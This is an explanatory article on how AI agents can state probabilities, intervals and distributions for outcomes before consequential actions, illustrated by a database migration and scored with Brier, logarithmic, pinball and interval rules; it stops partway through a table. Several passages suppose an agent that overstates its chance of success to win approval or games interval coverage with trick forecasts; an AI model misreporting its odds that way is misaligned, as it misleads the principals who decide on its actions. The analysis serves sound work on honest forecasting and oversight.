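# How an AI agent should state uncertainty about outcomes before consequential actions

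## What an agent can forecast before it acts

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can approve or stop its actions. Most of what an agent does is easy to redo, but deleted data may be gone for good and a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse. A consequential action is one whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. Before taking one, an agent can give its principal an outcome forecast, a statement about the results the action may have. People disagree about what form that statement should take, and much of the vocabulary they use comes from weather forecasting and statistics.

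An online shop keeps two million customer records in a database on an ageing server. The owner asks an agent to migrate the database to a new server tonight. The agent can forecast whether the migration will succeed, how many minutes the shop will be offline, and how many records will be lost. The first forecast is about an event, which either happens or doesn't, and the other two are about quantities.

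An agent has to define success before it can estimate the chance of it. Success might mean that the new server is answering queries by six in the morning, or that it is doing so and every record matches the original. The estimate also assumes that the owner approves the action. A single figure for success doesn't show how bad the possible failures are. Suppose the agent puts 90% on success. The remaining 10% might consist of a 7% chance that the agent gives up and restores the old server with nothing lost, a 2% chance of losing a few hundred records, and a 1% chance of losing nearly all of them. Another agent might also put 90% on success, but with the whole remaining 10% on losing nearly all the records. Any sensible owner would treat the two proposals differently.

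### An event, a quantity and a range of probabilities

"The migration has a 90% chance of success" is a point probability, a single number for the chance of an event.

"There is a 90% chance that the shop will be offline for between 12 and 45 minutes" is a prediction interval. It gives a lower and an upper value for a quantity, and the probability that the true value lies between them. If the remaining 10% is split equally between the two ends, 45 minutes is also the 95% quantile, the value that downtime has only a 5% chance of exceeding. An agent that gives a probability for every possible number of minutes provides a predictive distribution, from which the owner can work out any interval or quantile.

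An agent might give a range of probabilities when its evidence does not single out one figure, as in "The chance of success is somewhere between 85% and 95%." The two ends of this range are chances of an event, whereas the ends of an interval are values of a quantity. Theorists call the set of distributions behind such a range a credal set.

The outcomes are known by the next morning. If the shop was offline for 31 minutes, that downtime fell inside the prediction interval. But the migration either worked or failed, so its result can't fall inside a range like "between 85% and 95%".

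A correct interval can still leave out the outcome the owner most needs to know about. The first agent estimates a 97% chance of losing no records, so an interval from zero to zero has a better than 95% chance of containing the true number lost. But that interval omits the 1% chance of losing nearly two million records, which alone adds almost 20,000 records to the average loss.

Suppose the agent writes "90%, give or take 5". The owner could read this in at least four ways. The agent may be giving a range of probabilities without choosing a figure between 85% and 95%. It may be estimating the long-run success rate of migrations like this one. If 36 of 40 comparable migrations succeeded, the observed rate is 90% and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or about 5 points. The phrase would still not state the chance attached to that interval, which is roughly 68% for one standard error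 either way. The agent may instead be describing how far the figure is likely to move if it investigates further. Or it may be describing noise, because a language model that answers the same question ten times can give answers ranging from 85% to 95%.

These readings call for different decisions. Say the owner approves any migration with a chance of success above 88%. If the phrase means a range of probabilities, part of the range lies below the bar, and the forecast alone does not settle the matter. If it describes uncertainty about a long-run rate θ, that uncertainty averages out for a single night:

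P(success) = E[θ]

If θ is spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, the chance of success tonight is exactly 90%, and the owner approves. If "give or take" means that further checking could move the figure below the approval threshold, the agent should do a quick check first. If it means that the agent's estimate varies each time it is asked, the owner might ask several times and take the average. An agent can say which of these it means in a few more words, which is clearer than "give or take".

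### What makes a forecast good

Calibration is agreement between stated chances and observed frequencies. About 60% of the migrations an agent gives a 60% chance should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to attempts that succeed than to those that fail. An agent can have either without the other. In a record of ten migrations, for example, three agents forecast each outcome beforehand, and six migrations succeed while four fail.

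| Migrations | Result | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | success | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | failure | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 6–7 | success | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 8–10 | failure | 60% | 40% | 90% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated on this record because it gave each of ten migrations a 60% chance of success and six succeeded. But its forecasts are useless for telling a good attempt from a bad one, since they are all the same. Agent B is just as well calibrated. Four of the five migrations it gave an 80% chance succeeded, as did two of the five it gave 40%. Its forecasts also show which migrations are more likely to fail.

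The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 success-failure pairs. For agent A, all 24 are ties, which gives 0.5, the score expected from chance. For agent B, 12 pairs are in the right order, 10 are tied and 2 are in the wrong order, which gives (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Agent C scores a perfect 1 because every success had a forecast of 95% and every failure 90%. But C is badly calibrated, because all its forecasts were at least 90% and it succeeded only 60% of the time.

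An owner who approves any migration with a forecast of 70% or above would block all ten of A's, run five of B's with one failure, and run all ten of C's with four failures. C is therefore the most dangerous of the three if the owner takes the forecasts at face value. But an owner who had kept C's record could fix this by raising the threshold to somewhere between 90% and 95%, while changing the threshold would not help with A.

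Ten forecasts are far too few to establish calibration. If each of an agent's migrations had an independent 60% chance of success, exactly six out of ten would succeed only about a quarter of the time. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so a principal cannot tell from a single 90% forecast whether the agent is well calibrated.

For intervals, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If an agent gives 90% intervals for downtime, about nine in ten should contain the actual downtime. As with calibration, an agent can achieve good coverage without knowing anything. It could forecast "between zero minutes and a week" nine times and "between zero and one second" the tenth time, and still get about 90% coverage. Sharpness, which is how narrow or concentrated the forecasts are, distinguishes this agent from one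 that forecasts 12 to 45 minutes and is right as often. Sharpness has no value by itself, since it depends only on the forecasts and not on what happened. C's forecasts were more concentrated than B's but much further from the truth. Proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score by stating what it believes, reward both calibration and informativeness.

### Why a task is harder to forecast than an answer

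A language model that answers a geography question and says it is 90% confident is assessing an answer it has already given, which is either right or wrong. An agent that gives a migration a 90% chance of success before starting is forecasting a result that doesn't exist yet. That result depends on actions the agent has not taken, in a system that will change while it works.

The risk of failure compounds over many steps. Suppose the migration has twenty necessary steps, each with a 99% chance of going well. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them go well is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, compared with about 36% if each step had a 95% chance. But the steps may not be independent. One mistaken belief about how the old server stores accented names might be behind every possible failure. The steps would then all succeed or all fail together, and the chance of success could be as high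 as 99%. If the possible failures never coincide, it is 1 − 20 × 0.01, or 80%. The agent may also be able to repair its errors. If it notices and fixes half of them, it has in effect a 99.5% chance at each step, and 0.995²⁰ is about 90%. An agent could therefore know its reliability at each step and still greatly overestimate or underestimate its chance of completing the whole task, although in tests agents have mostly overestimated.

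To forecast well, the agent also has to predict what other people, other programs and the agent itself will do during the task. While it copies records overnight, customers may keep placing orders, and a backup job that nobody mentioned may start at two in the morning and lock a table. If the agent retries a slow transfer, the retry can add to the load and make the transfer slower.

The agent can make up for some of this by gathering information before it acts, for example by rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database. Suppose it initially gives the migration a 90% chance of success, and the rehearsal would pass 95% of the time if the real migration were going to succeed but only 20% of the time if it were going to fail. The rehearsal then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success is 0.855 / 0.875, or about 98%, after a pass and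 0.045 / 0.125, or 36%, after a failure. The original 90% is the average of these two updated forecasts, weighted by the probability of each rehearsal result, so it was not a mistake in either case.

A forecast about a task needs to include the time it was made, which is mostly unnecessary for confidence in a finished answer. In a server migration, the most important time is just before the switch to the new server. Until then, the agent can abandon the job and lose only an hour's work. Afterwards, new orders arrive on the new server, and returning to the old one would lose them. If the switch is planned for midnight, a forecast made at nine in the evening has to allow for the chance that the agent will sensibly stop before switching, but a forecast made at midnight no longer does.

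### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave. All three are relevant to consequential actions, but a model could follow much of their guidance without ever giving its principal a probability.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses such actions at length. The company describes it as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The October 27, 2025 version has two sections on agents. Both sections are at the "root" level, meaning that neither developers nor users can override them. OpenAI added them in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

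OpenAI requires the model and user to agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. It suggests recording the scope in a fixed format, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. It also requires a timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example, a model about to book a business trip proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial steps, because people who confirm everything start doing so automatically.

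The other section concerns side effects, "especially irreversible ones". OpenAI wants models to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. Before a step that is hard to reverse, it wants them to take precautions such as backing up the current state, completing a dry run and writing down how to undo the step. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails. The approved reply warns that mistakes could be hard to undo and offers to archive the messages instead.

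These sections ask for numerical limits on cost and time, but not for chances of success or ranges of harm. OpenAI tells the model to minimise "expected irreversible costs" when a user's goals are unclear. An expected cost is a probability multiplied by a loss, so the model has to make at least a rough estimate of this kind to comply, but neither section requires it to show the estimate to the user. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, and it concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

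OpenAI has since revised the document. The December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers, and the August 18, 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's announcement of the section didn't mention a numerical format. The title suggests something close to self-forecasting, but a model could state clearly that it sometimes makes mistakes with databases without telling the owner how likely a mistake is in the operation it is about to run.

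Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also be especially cautious about potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before one. The constitution doesn't require Claude to state a probability or interval at that point. Conveying one's actual confidence is also a weaker standard than statistical calibration, because an agent that is 90% confident and says so meets it even if it succeeds only half the time.

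Microsoft's document is the newest and the least settled. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The draft's central concern is that people keep meaningful control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that the draft ranks such control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That priority leaves the final decision on the migration to the shop owner, but it doesn't establish what the agent should tell the owner about the odds beforehand.

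## The view that one probability per outcome is enough

A single probability has two main advantages over a more elaborate forecast. If an action will either succeed or fail, and a principal must approve or refuse it on the evidence available now, one probability is all the principal needs to know about the odds. It is also the easiest kind of forecast to grade afterwards.

### The approval threshold

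Suppose a successful migration would gain the shop owner B and a failed one would cost L, compared with leaving the database where it is. If the chance of success is p, approving the migration is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)L

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the owner should approve when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L)

If the new server would save $10,000 and a failure would cost $90,000, approving it gains money on average only when the chance of success is above 90 / (10 + 90), or 90%. The owner works out this threshold from the stakes and compares it with the agent's probability. At a 94% chance of success, the owner gains $4,000 on average by approving, and at 86% the owner loses $4,000.

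Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above with H in place of L. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same rule for language models, which would answer a question only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, so the penalty at a 90% threshold is nine points.

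Djulbegovic and colleagues report that few clinicians use the rule, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. An owner who calculates a threshold of 90% might also be reluctant to approve a migration with a 91% chance of success. The owner may have underestimated how bad a failure would be, or may not trust the agent's figure.

One probability is also enough to decide whether to investigate first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. If the rehearsal described earlier costs $500 and the stakes are the same as above, the thresholds are about 67% and 98.6%. At 90%, approving outright is worth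 $0 on average, while rehearsing and going ahead only after a pass is worth $6,250.

### Why the average is enough for a single choice

An agent may be unsure about the probability itself. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the old database stores names in a standard format and a 20% chance that the format is unusual. The migration has a 97% chance of success with the standard format and a 50% chance with the unusual one. The average is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50%, or 87.6%, which is below the threshold. Calculating the two cases separately leads to the same decision. Approval gains $7,000 on average with the standard format and loses $40,000 on average with the unusual one, so the overall average is 0.8 × $7,000 − 0.2 × $40,000, a loss of $2,400.

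The two methods have to agree. If θ is the uncertain chance of success, the value of approving is a straight-line function of θ, so its average depends only on the average of θ:

E[θB − (1 − θ)L] = E[θ]B − (1 − E[θ])L

Any other distribution with a mean of 87.6% would lead to the same decision. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, stresses that the right summary is the mean, not the median. In this example the median is 97%, and an owner who relied on it would approve a losing bet. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that risk analysts waste effort by describing uncertainty about a probability if the final decision must rest on present information.

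Elga (2010) goes further in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, arguing from sequences of bets that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with inexact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The owner's case doesn't depend on who is right, because the equation above only concerns what to do with a distribution over θ once the agent has one.

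But the equation assumes a single choice. A hosting company might approve ten migrations at once and be able to survive two failures but not three. If each migration independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of three or more failures is 7%. If the agent instead thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 100% for every migration or 80% for every migration, the mean is still 90%, but the chance of three or more failures is 16%. Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, makes this point with simulations and adds that an agent that keeps retrying an action until it works is also making repeated trials. A defender of point probabilities can answer that the company should have asked for the chance that three or more migrations fail, which is again one number.

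### How to score a single probability

Let q be the probability the agent states, and let y be 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is (q − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln q after a success and −ln(1 − q) after a failure. Lower scores are better for both.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper scoring rule strictly proper if no other statement does as well as the forecaster's real belief. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. An agent that believes the chance is p expects

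p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent says, and (q − p)² is smallest only when q equals p.

Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 70% but says 90% to win approval.

| Rule and statement | Score after success | Score after failure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier, says 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
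| Logarithmic, says 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic, says 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better whenever the migration succeeds, but the agent expects it to score worse overall. Not every plausible rule discourages exaggeration in this way. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, also lists the absolute loss, |q − y|. Under that rule, the same agent would expect a loss of 0.42 for saying 70%, 0.34 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty. An agent that prioritizes approval over its score may exaggerate under any of these rules.

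The Brier score is also directly connected to the approval threshold. Suppose many owners have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with the stakes scaled so that B + L = 1 for each. If the agent says 90% when the true probability is 70%, every owner with a threshold between those figures approves an action they should have refused. Their losses, averaged over all the owners, are (0.9 − 0.7)² / 2, half the agent's Brier penalty for exaggerating.

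Consequential actions tend to have probability thresholds near 100%, where the choice of score matters. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0% and 100%. Saying 99.9% when the truth is 99% has the same expected penalty under the Brier score as saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%, but more than 80 times the penalty under the logarithmic score. If an agent says 100% and fails, its logarithmic score is infinitely bad. That penalty is fair, but it makes averages awkward to use.

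### Records, comparisons and rules

An agent that warns that a migration "might" fail can hardly be wrong. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" could mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. An agent that puts the chance of success between 5% and 100% also commits itself to almost nothing. Hedging with a point probability is penalised, because an agent that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time, however predictable its failures are. Ranges are harder to score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) recovers earlier proofs that no strictly proper score exists for ranges if the forecaster doesn't know how the decision-maker will use them, although it also presents a randomised score that overcomes this problem.

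Single scores make it possible to rank forecasters. The public forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus grade people this way, the first with the Brier score and the second with the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that training on a reward based on the Brier score cut the model's average score from 0.250 to 0.052.

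Such figures depend heavily on the tasks, so the improvement may be less impressive than it looks. On tasks that succeed 5% of the time, an agent that always said 5% would have an average Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A more telling result is that the success rate rose from 24% to 49% among the 5% of steps at which the model was most confident. An owner choosing between two agents should compare their scores on the same set of migrations.

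A rule can also use the number directly. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps. It gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and lets the agent proceed only if the score is no higher than a calibrated threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a separate AI system that estimates the probability of harm from another agent's actions and can block an action if that probability exceeds a limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the idea, which compares the odds of harm with the odds if the system abstains. That comparison would matter to the shop owner, whose ageing server might fail by itself if nobody migrates the data.

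Such rules still need a sensible limit on the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails in a simulation where harmful actions killed the agent. A guardrail using the average probability of harm prevented every death at a low limit, but the agent died often at higher ones. With a limit of 10%, deaths were also common under a "cheating" guardrail that used the true probabilities, so averaging was not the only cause. A 10% limit is very loose for an agent that acts repeatedly, because twenty independent actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, have an 88% chance of causing harm at least once.

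The agent could also apply the threshold itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, without an outside rule that converts a stated confidence into a decision. An agent trained this way might follow the owner's 90% threshold without reporting a number, but the owner would then have no forecast to check the next morning.

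### One probability for each level of harm

The weakest part of the simple rule is L, because some failures are worse than others. The two agents described earlier both put 90% on success. Suppose the owner values the possible results as follows.

| Result | Value to owner | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +$10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Old server restored, nothing lost | −$1,000 | 7% | 0% |
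| A few hundred records lost | −$20,000 | 2% | 0% |
| Nearly all records lost | −$500,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Average value of approving | | +$3,530 | −$41,000 |

The average cost of a failure is $54,700 for the first agent and $500,000 for the second. The approval threshold is therefore about 85% for the first proposal and 98% for the second, so the same 90% is enough to approve the first but well below the threshold for the second. If each agent gives a separate probability for each level of harm, the owner can see this difference without needing intervals. The list can also include partial successes, such as a migration that works but leaves the shop's search slow for a week, each with its own value and probability. The argument about averages also applies here, because the value of approving is linear in each probability in the list.

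Levels should differ by whether the harm can be undone as well as by its size. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, distinguishes the size of the direct harm (a $500 transfer or a $500,000 one) from the number of people or systems affected and from whether anyone can undo the action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also separates reversible from irreversible harm, on the grounds that only prevention works against irreversible harm. For the shop, "records lost but recoverable from backup" and "records lost for good" should be different levels even if the number of records is the same.

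A rule can then limit the worst outcomes as well as the average. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes letting an agent proceed only if its expected loss is below a set level, the chance of a loss above that level is small, and acting is expected to be no worse than abstaining. An owner could similarly require a positive average value and at most a 2% chance of losing nearly all the records. The first agent's proposal would pass both tests, and the second's would fail both.

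These forecasts are easy to score if the agent states the chance of each level "or worse". The first agent gives 10% for any failure, 3% for any lost records and 1% for losing nearly all of them. If the migration loses a few hundred records, the three Brier scores are 0.81, 0.94 and 0.0001. Adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold gives the continuous ranked probability score, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, but the agent must then state what is in effect a full distribution. A short list of levels is easier to read, but it covers only the harms that someone thought to include.

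### More than one possible action

A failure probability can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision if the principal can do more than approve or refuse. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could continue a task, hand it to an expert or quit. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they replayed runs to the same point and tried each option from there. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Recalibrating the agents' confidence scores cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

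Zhang and colleagues got better results when they trained the same kind of monitor to predict whether the expert would succeed. The average value lost through poor choices fell from 0.513 to 0.124. In a live test of 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of intervening handed over less often than one triggered by predicted failure (35% against 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. These results are a strong argument against relying on one failure probability, but they are compatible with point probabilities in general. The principal needs a probability for each available action, such as the chance of success if a database specialist takes over.

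### Precise numbers and thin evidence

"93%" can sound like careful counting when the agent has only guessed. With a threshold of 90%, though, rounding to the more modest-seeming "about 90%" could hide whether the chance is 86%, which the owner should refuse, or 94%, which the owner should approve. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts made by people, and found that reducing the numbers to categories like those in common verbal expressions consistently made them less accurate. The same may not hold for an agent whose answers vary by ten points each time someone asks, though rounding wouldn't remove that noise.

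The agent can give the exact figure and briefly describe the evidence behind it, such as "93%, based on 40 similar migrations" or "93%, but I haven't looked at the backup system yet." An owner who has to decide immediately should treat the two forecasts alike. If the migration can wait until tomorrow, the second forecast is a good reason to look at the backup system first.

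## The view that agents should give intervals or full distributions

Owners often want to know quantities about a migration, such as minutes offline, dollars spent or records lost. An agent can give a single probability for a quantity only after someone picks a cut-off, such as "more than 60 minutes offline", and the agent may not know which cut-off matters to the owner. If the agent states a predictive distribution instead, the owner can apply any cut-off later. The two views differ only for quantities, because when an action can only succeed or fail, one probability gives the full distribution.

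### The same average, different decisions

An agent might have two ways to move a shop's data. A slow copy would keep the shop offline for 25 to 35 minutes, with every duration in that range equally likely. A faster tool usually takes 20 minutes but has a 10% chance of jamming, which would keep the shop offline for 120 minutes. Both options average 30 minutes of downtime (for the faster tool, 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 120 = 30). Three owners who each lose $100 per minute offline would still not all make the same choice.

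| Owner's situation | Expected cost, slow copy | Expected cost, fast tool |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| A sale starts after 60 minutes, and missing the start costs $20,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Pending orders lapse after 22 minutes, which costs $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,200 |

All three owners could use the same distribution of time offline. Point probabilities would be enough for the second owner, who only needs the chance of more than 60 minutes offline, and the third, who only needs the chance of more than 22. But to choose those thresholds, the agent would have to know about the sale or the pending orders before it made the forecast, and owners forget to mention such things or learn about them an hour later.

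Sometimes the owner has to choose a quantity, such as how long to tell customers the shop will be closed, and an approval threshold doesn't determine that number. Suppose each announced minute that turns out to be unnecessary costs $5 in lost sales, while each minute of overrun costs $95 in refunds and complaints. Announcing one more minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of an overrun is above 5%, because at 5% the expected saving (0.05 × $95) equals the expected loss (0.95 × $5). The owner should therefore announce the 95% quantile of downtime, which is 34.5 minutes for the slow copy and 120 for the fast tool. Neither figure can be calculated from the average downtime alone.

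### The pinball loss

The owner's costs, divided by 100, are also a rule for grading a stated quantile. If an agent states r as the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the pinball loss is

τ(y − r) if y is at least r

(1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below r

Lower scores are better. If an agent says that the 95% quantile of downtime is 45 minutes, it scores 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 when the shop is offline for 31 minutes and 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 when it is offline for 60. The score penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so the agent does best with a figure that downtime seldom exceeds. At τ = 0.5 it penalizes both equally, and the best answer is the median.

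Gneiting and Raftery show that this rule is proper, so an agent minimises its expected loss by stating the quantile it believes to be correct. Applying the same increasing function, such as a logarithm, to both r and y before scoring keeps the rule proper, so principals can choose the scale.

### The interval score

A central 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, leaving a 5% chance at each end. In general, a central interval with probability 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. If the agent states the interval [L, U] and the outcome is y, the interval score is

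(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero when y is inside the interval. Gneiting and Raftery trace this rule to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), and many authors call it the Winkler score. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for the two endpoints.

The proof that honesty is the best policy needs only one step. Suppose the agent raises U by a minute. The interval becomes a minute wider, which always adds 1 to the score. If downtime would have exceeded U, the miss becomes a minute smaller, which saves 2/α. The expected change is

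1 − (2/α) × P(y > U)

Raising the upper bound U improves the expected score until the chance that the outcome exceeds U falls to α/2, so the best U is the 1 − α/2 quantile. Likewise, the best lower bound L is the α/2 quantile. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 points for each minute by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

Suppose that downtime will be either 30 minutes or 60.

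| Stated 90% interval | Score if 30 | Score if 60 | Expected score, 10% chance of 60 | Expected score, 25% chance of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 minutes | 40 | 240 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 to 80 minutes | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If p is the chance of 60 minutes, the interval from 10 to 50 has an expected score of 40 + 200p. It beats the interval from 5 to 80 when that score is less than 75, so when p is below 17.5%. The break-even point is well above 5% because the narrow interval misses by only ten minutes and is 35 minutes narrower. An agent that knew downtime would be either 30 or 60 minutes would do better than both intervals by stating 30 to 60, or 30 alone if the chance of 60 minutes was below 5%.

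A principal who wants to use this score should ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles, not just "a 90% interval", because infinitely many intervals contain 90% of a distribution, including one that starts at the bottom and one that ends at the top. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a lopsided distribution that has most of its probability near zero. The shortest 75% interval has a length of 0.13 and exactly the right coverage. A second interval is longer, at 0.19, and contains only 70% of the probability. The second still gets the better (lower) interval score, 0.26 compared with 0.29, because its ends are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles.

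Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no scoring rule makes the shortest interval with a given coverage the forecaster's unique best answer. Downtime and losses usually have lopsided distributions, for which the shortest interval differs from the central one. If an agent reports the shortest interval and the owner grades it as a central interval, they would often disagree about which forecasts were good.

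### How an agent can game coverage

An owner who only checks that 90% of outcomes fall inside the agent's 90% intervals can be fooled by the trick described earlier, in which the agent states "zero minutes to a week" nine times and "zero to one second" the tenth. The interval score penalizes this trick. Each week-long interval adds 10,080 points, one for each minute of width, and missing a 30-minute outage adds about 600, so this agent averages roughly 9,100. An agent that always says "12 to 45 minutes" and misses one time in ten by ten minutes averages 33 + 20 = 53.

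Requiring short intervals as well as good coverage does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent has nine routine migrations, for which it can predict downtime to within two minutes, and one risky migration that could take anywhere from ten minutes to ten hours. It can give narrow intervals that cover all nine routine migrations and a single value for the risky one. It would then have 90% coverage and a very small average width, but its forecast would be useless for the risky migration, where the owner most needs a good one.

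Gneiting and Raftery found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated a series whose variability changes from one step to the next, then used each of three methods to produce 100,000 intervals at the 95% level.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles that reflect current conditions | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
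| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method with the smallest average width shrinks its interval to a single point when variability is highest. It would have ranked first if judged by coverage and width, but it ranks below the quantiles that reflect current conditions on the interval score.

A flat bonus for containing the outcome fails for a similar reason. Suppose the owner awards one point for each hit and deducts one point for every 100 minutes of width. If downtime follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ minutes, an honest 90% interval is 3.29σ minutes wide and earns 0.9 − 0.0329σ points on average. Once σ is above about 27 minutes, that average is negative, and the agent would score higher with an interval of zero width, which scores zero. Askanazi and colleagues call this Casella's paradox. The interval score avoids it because the penalty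 grows with the size of the miss.

Agents already give intervals, but these are narrower than their accuracy justifies. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of how many tokens an agent will use on a task. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. Before starting, agents stated 90% intervals with an average width of about 354,000 tokens. Intervals from a separate statistical model, adjusted on past runs, had an average width of 753,000. The agents' intervals scored worse, averaging 3.3 million against 1.5 million (lower is better), because they missed so often and by so much.

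### Scoring a whole distribution

Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do well to abandon intervals for full distributions, which carry more information and which established rules can compare. One such rule is CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score mentioned earlier. Let F(x) be the agent's stated chance that downtime will be at most x minutes, and let y be the actual downtime. Then

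CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the term inside the integral is the Brier score for the forecast "the shop will be back within x minutes". The owner can also calculate CRPS from the pinball losses at every level τ:

CRPS = 2 ∫ (pinball loss of the stated τ quantile) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

A third formula is useful when an agent has a set of simulated outcomes and no equation for F. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution,

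CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The result is in minutes, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so an owner can compare an agent that says "20 minutes" with one that gives a distribution. Here are four forecasts for the fast tool, which has a 10% chance of jamming.

| Forecast | CRPS if 20 minutes | CRPS if 120 minutes | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 20 minutes, 10% on 120 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
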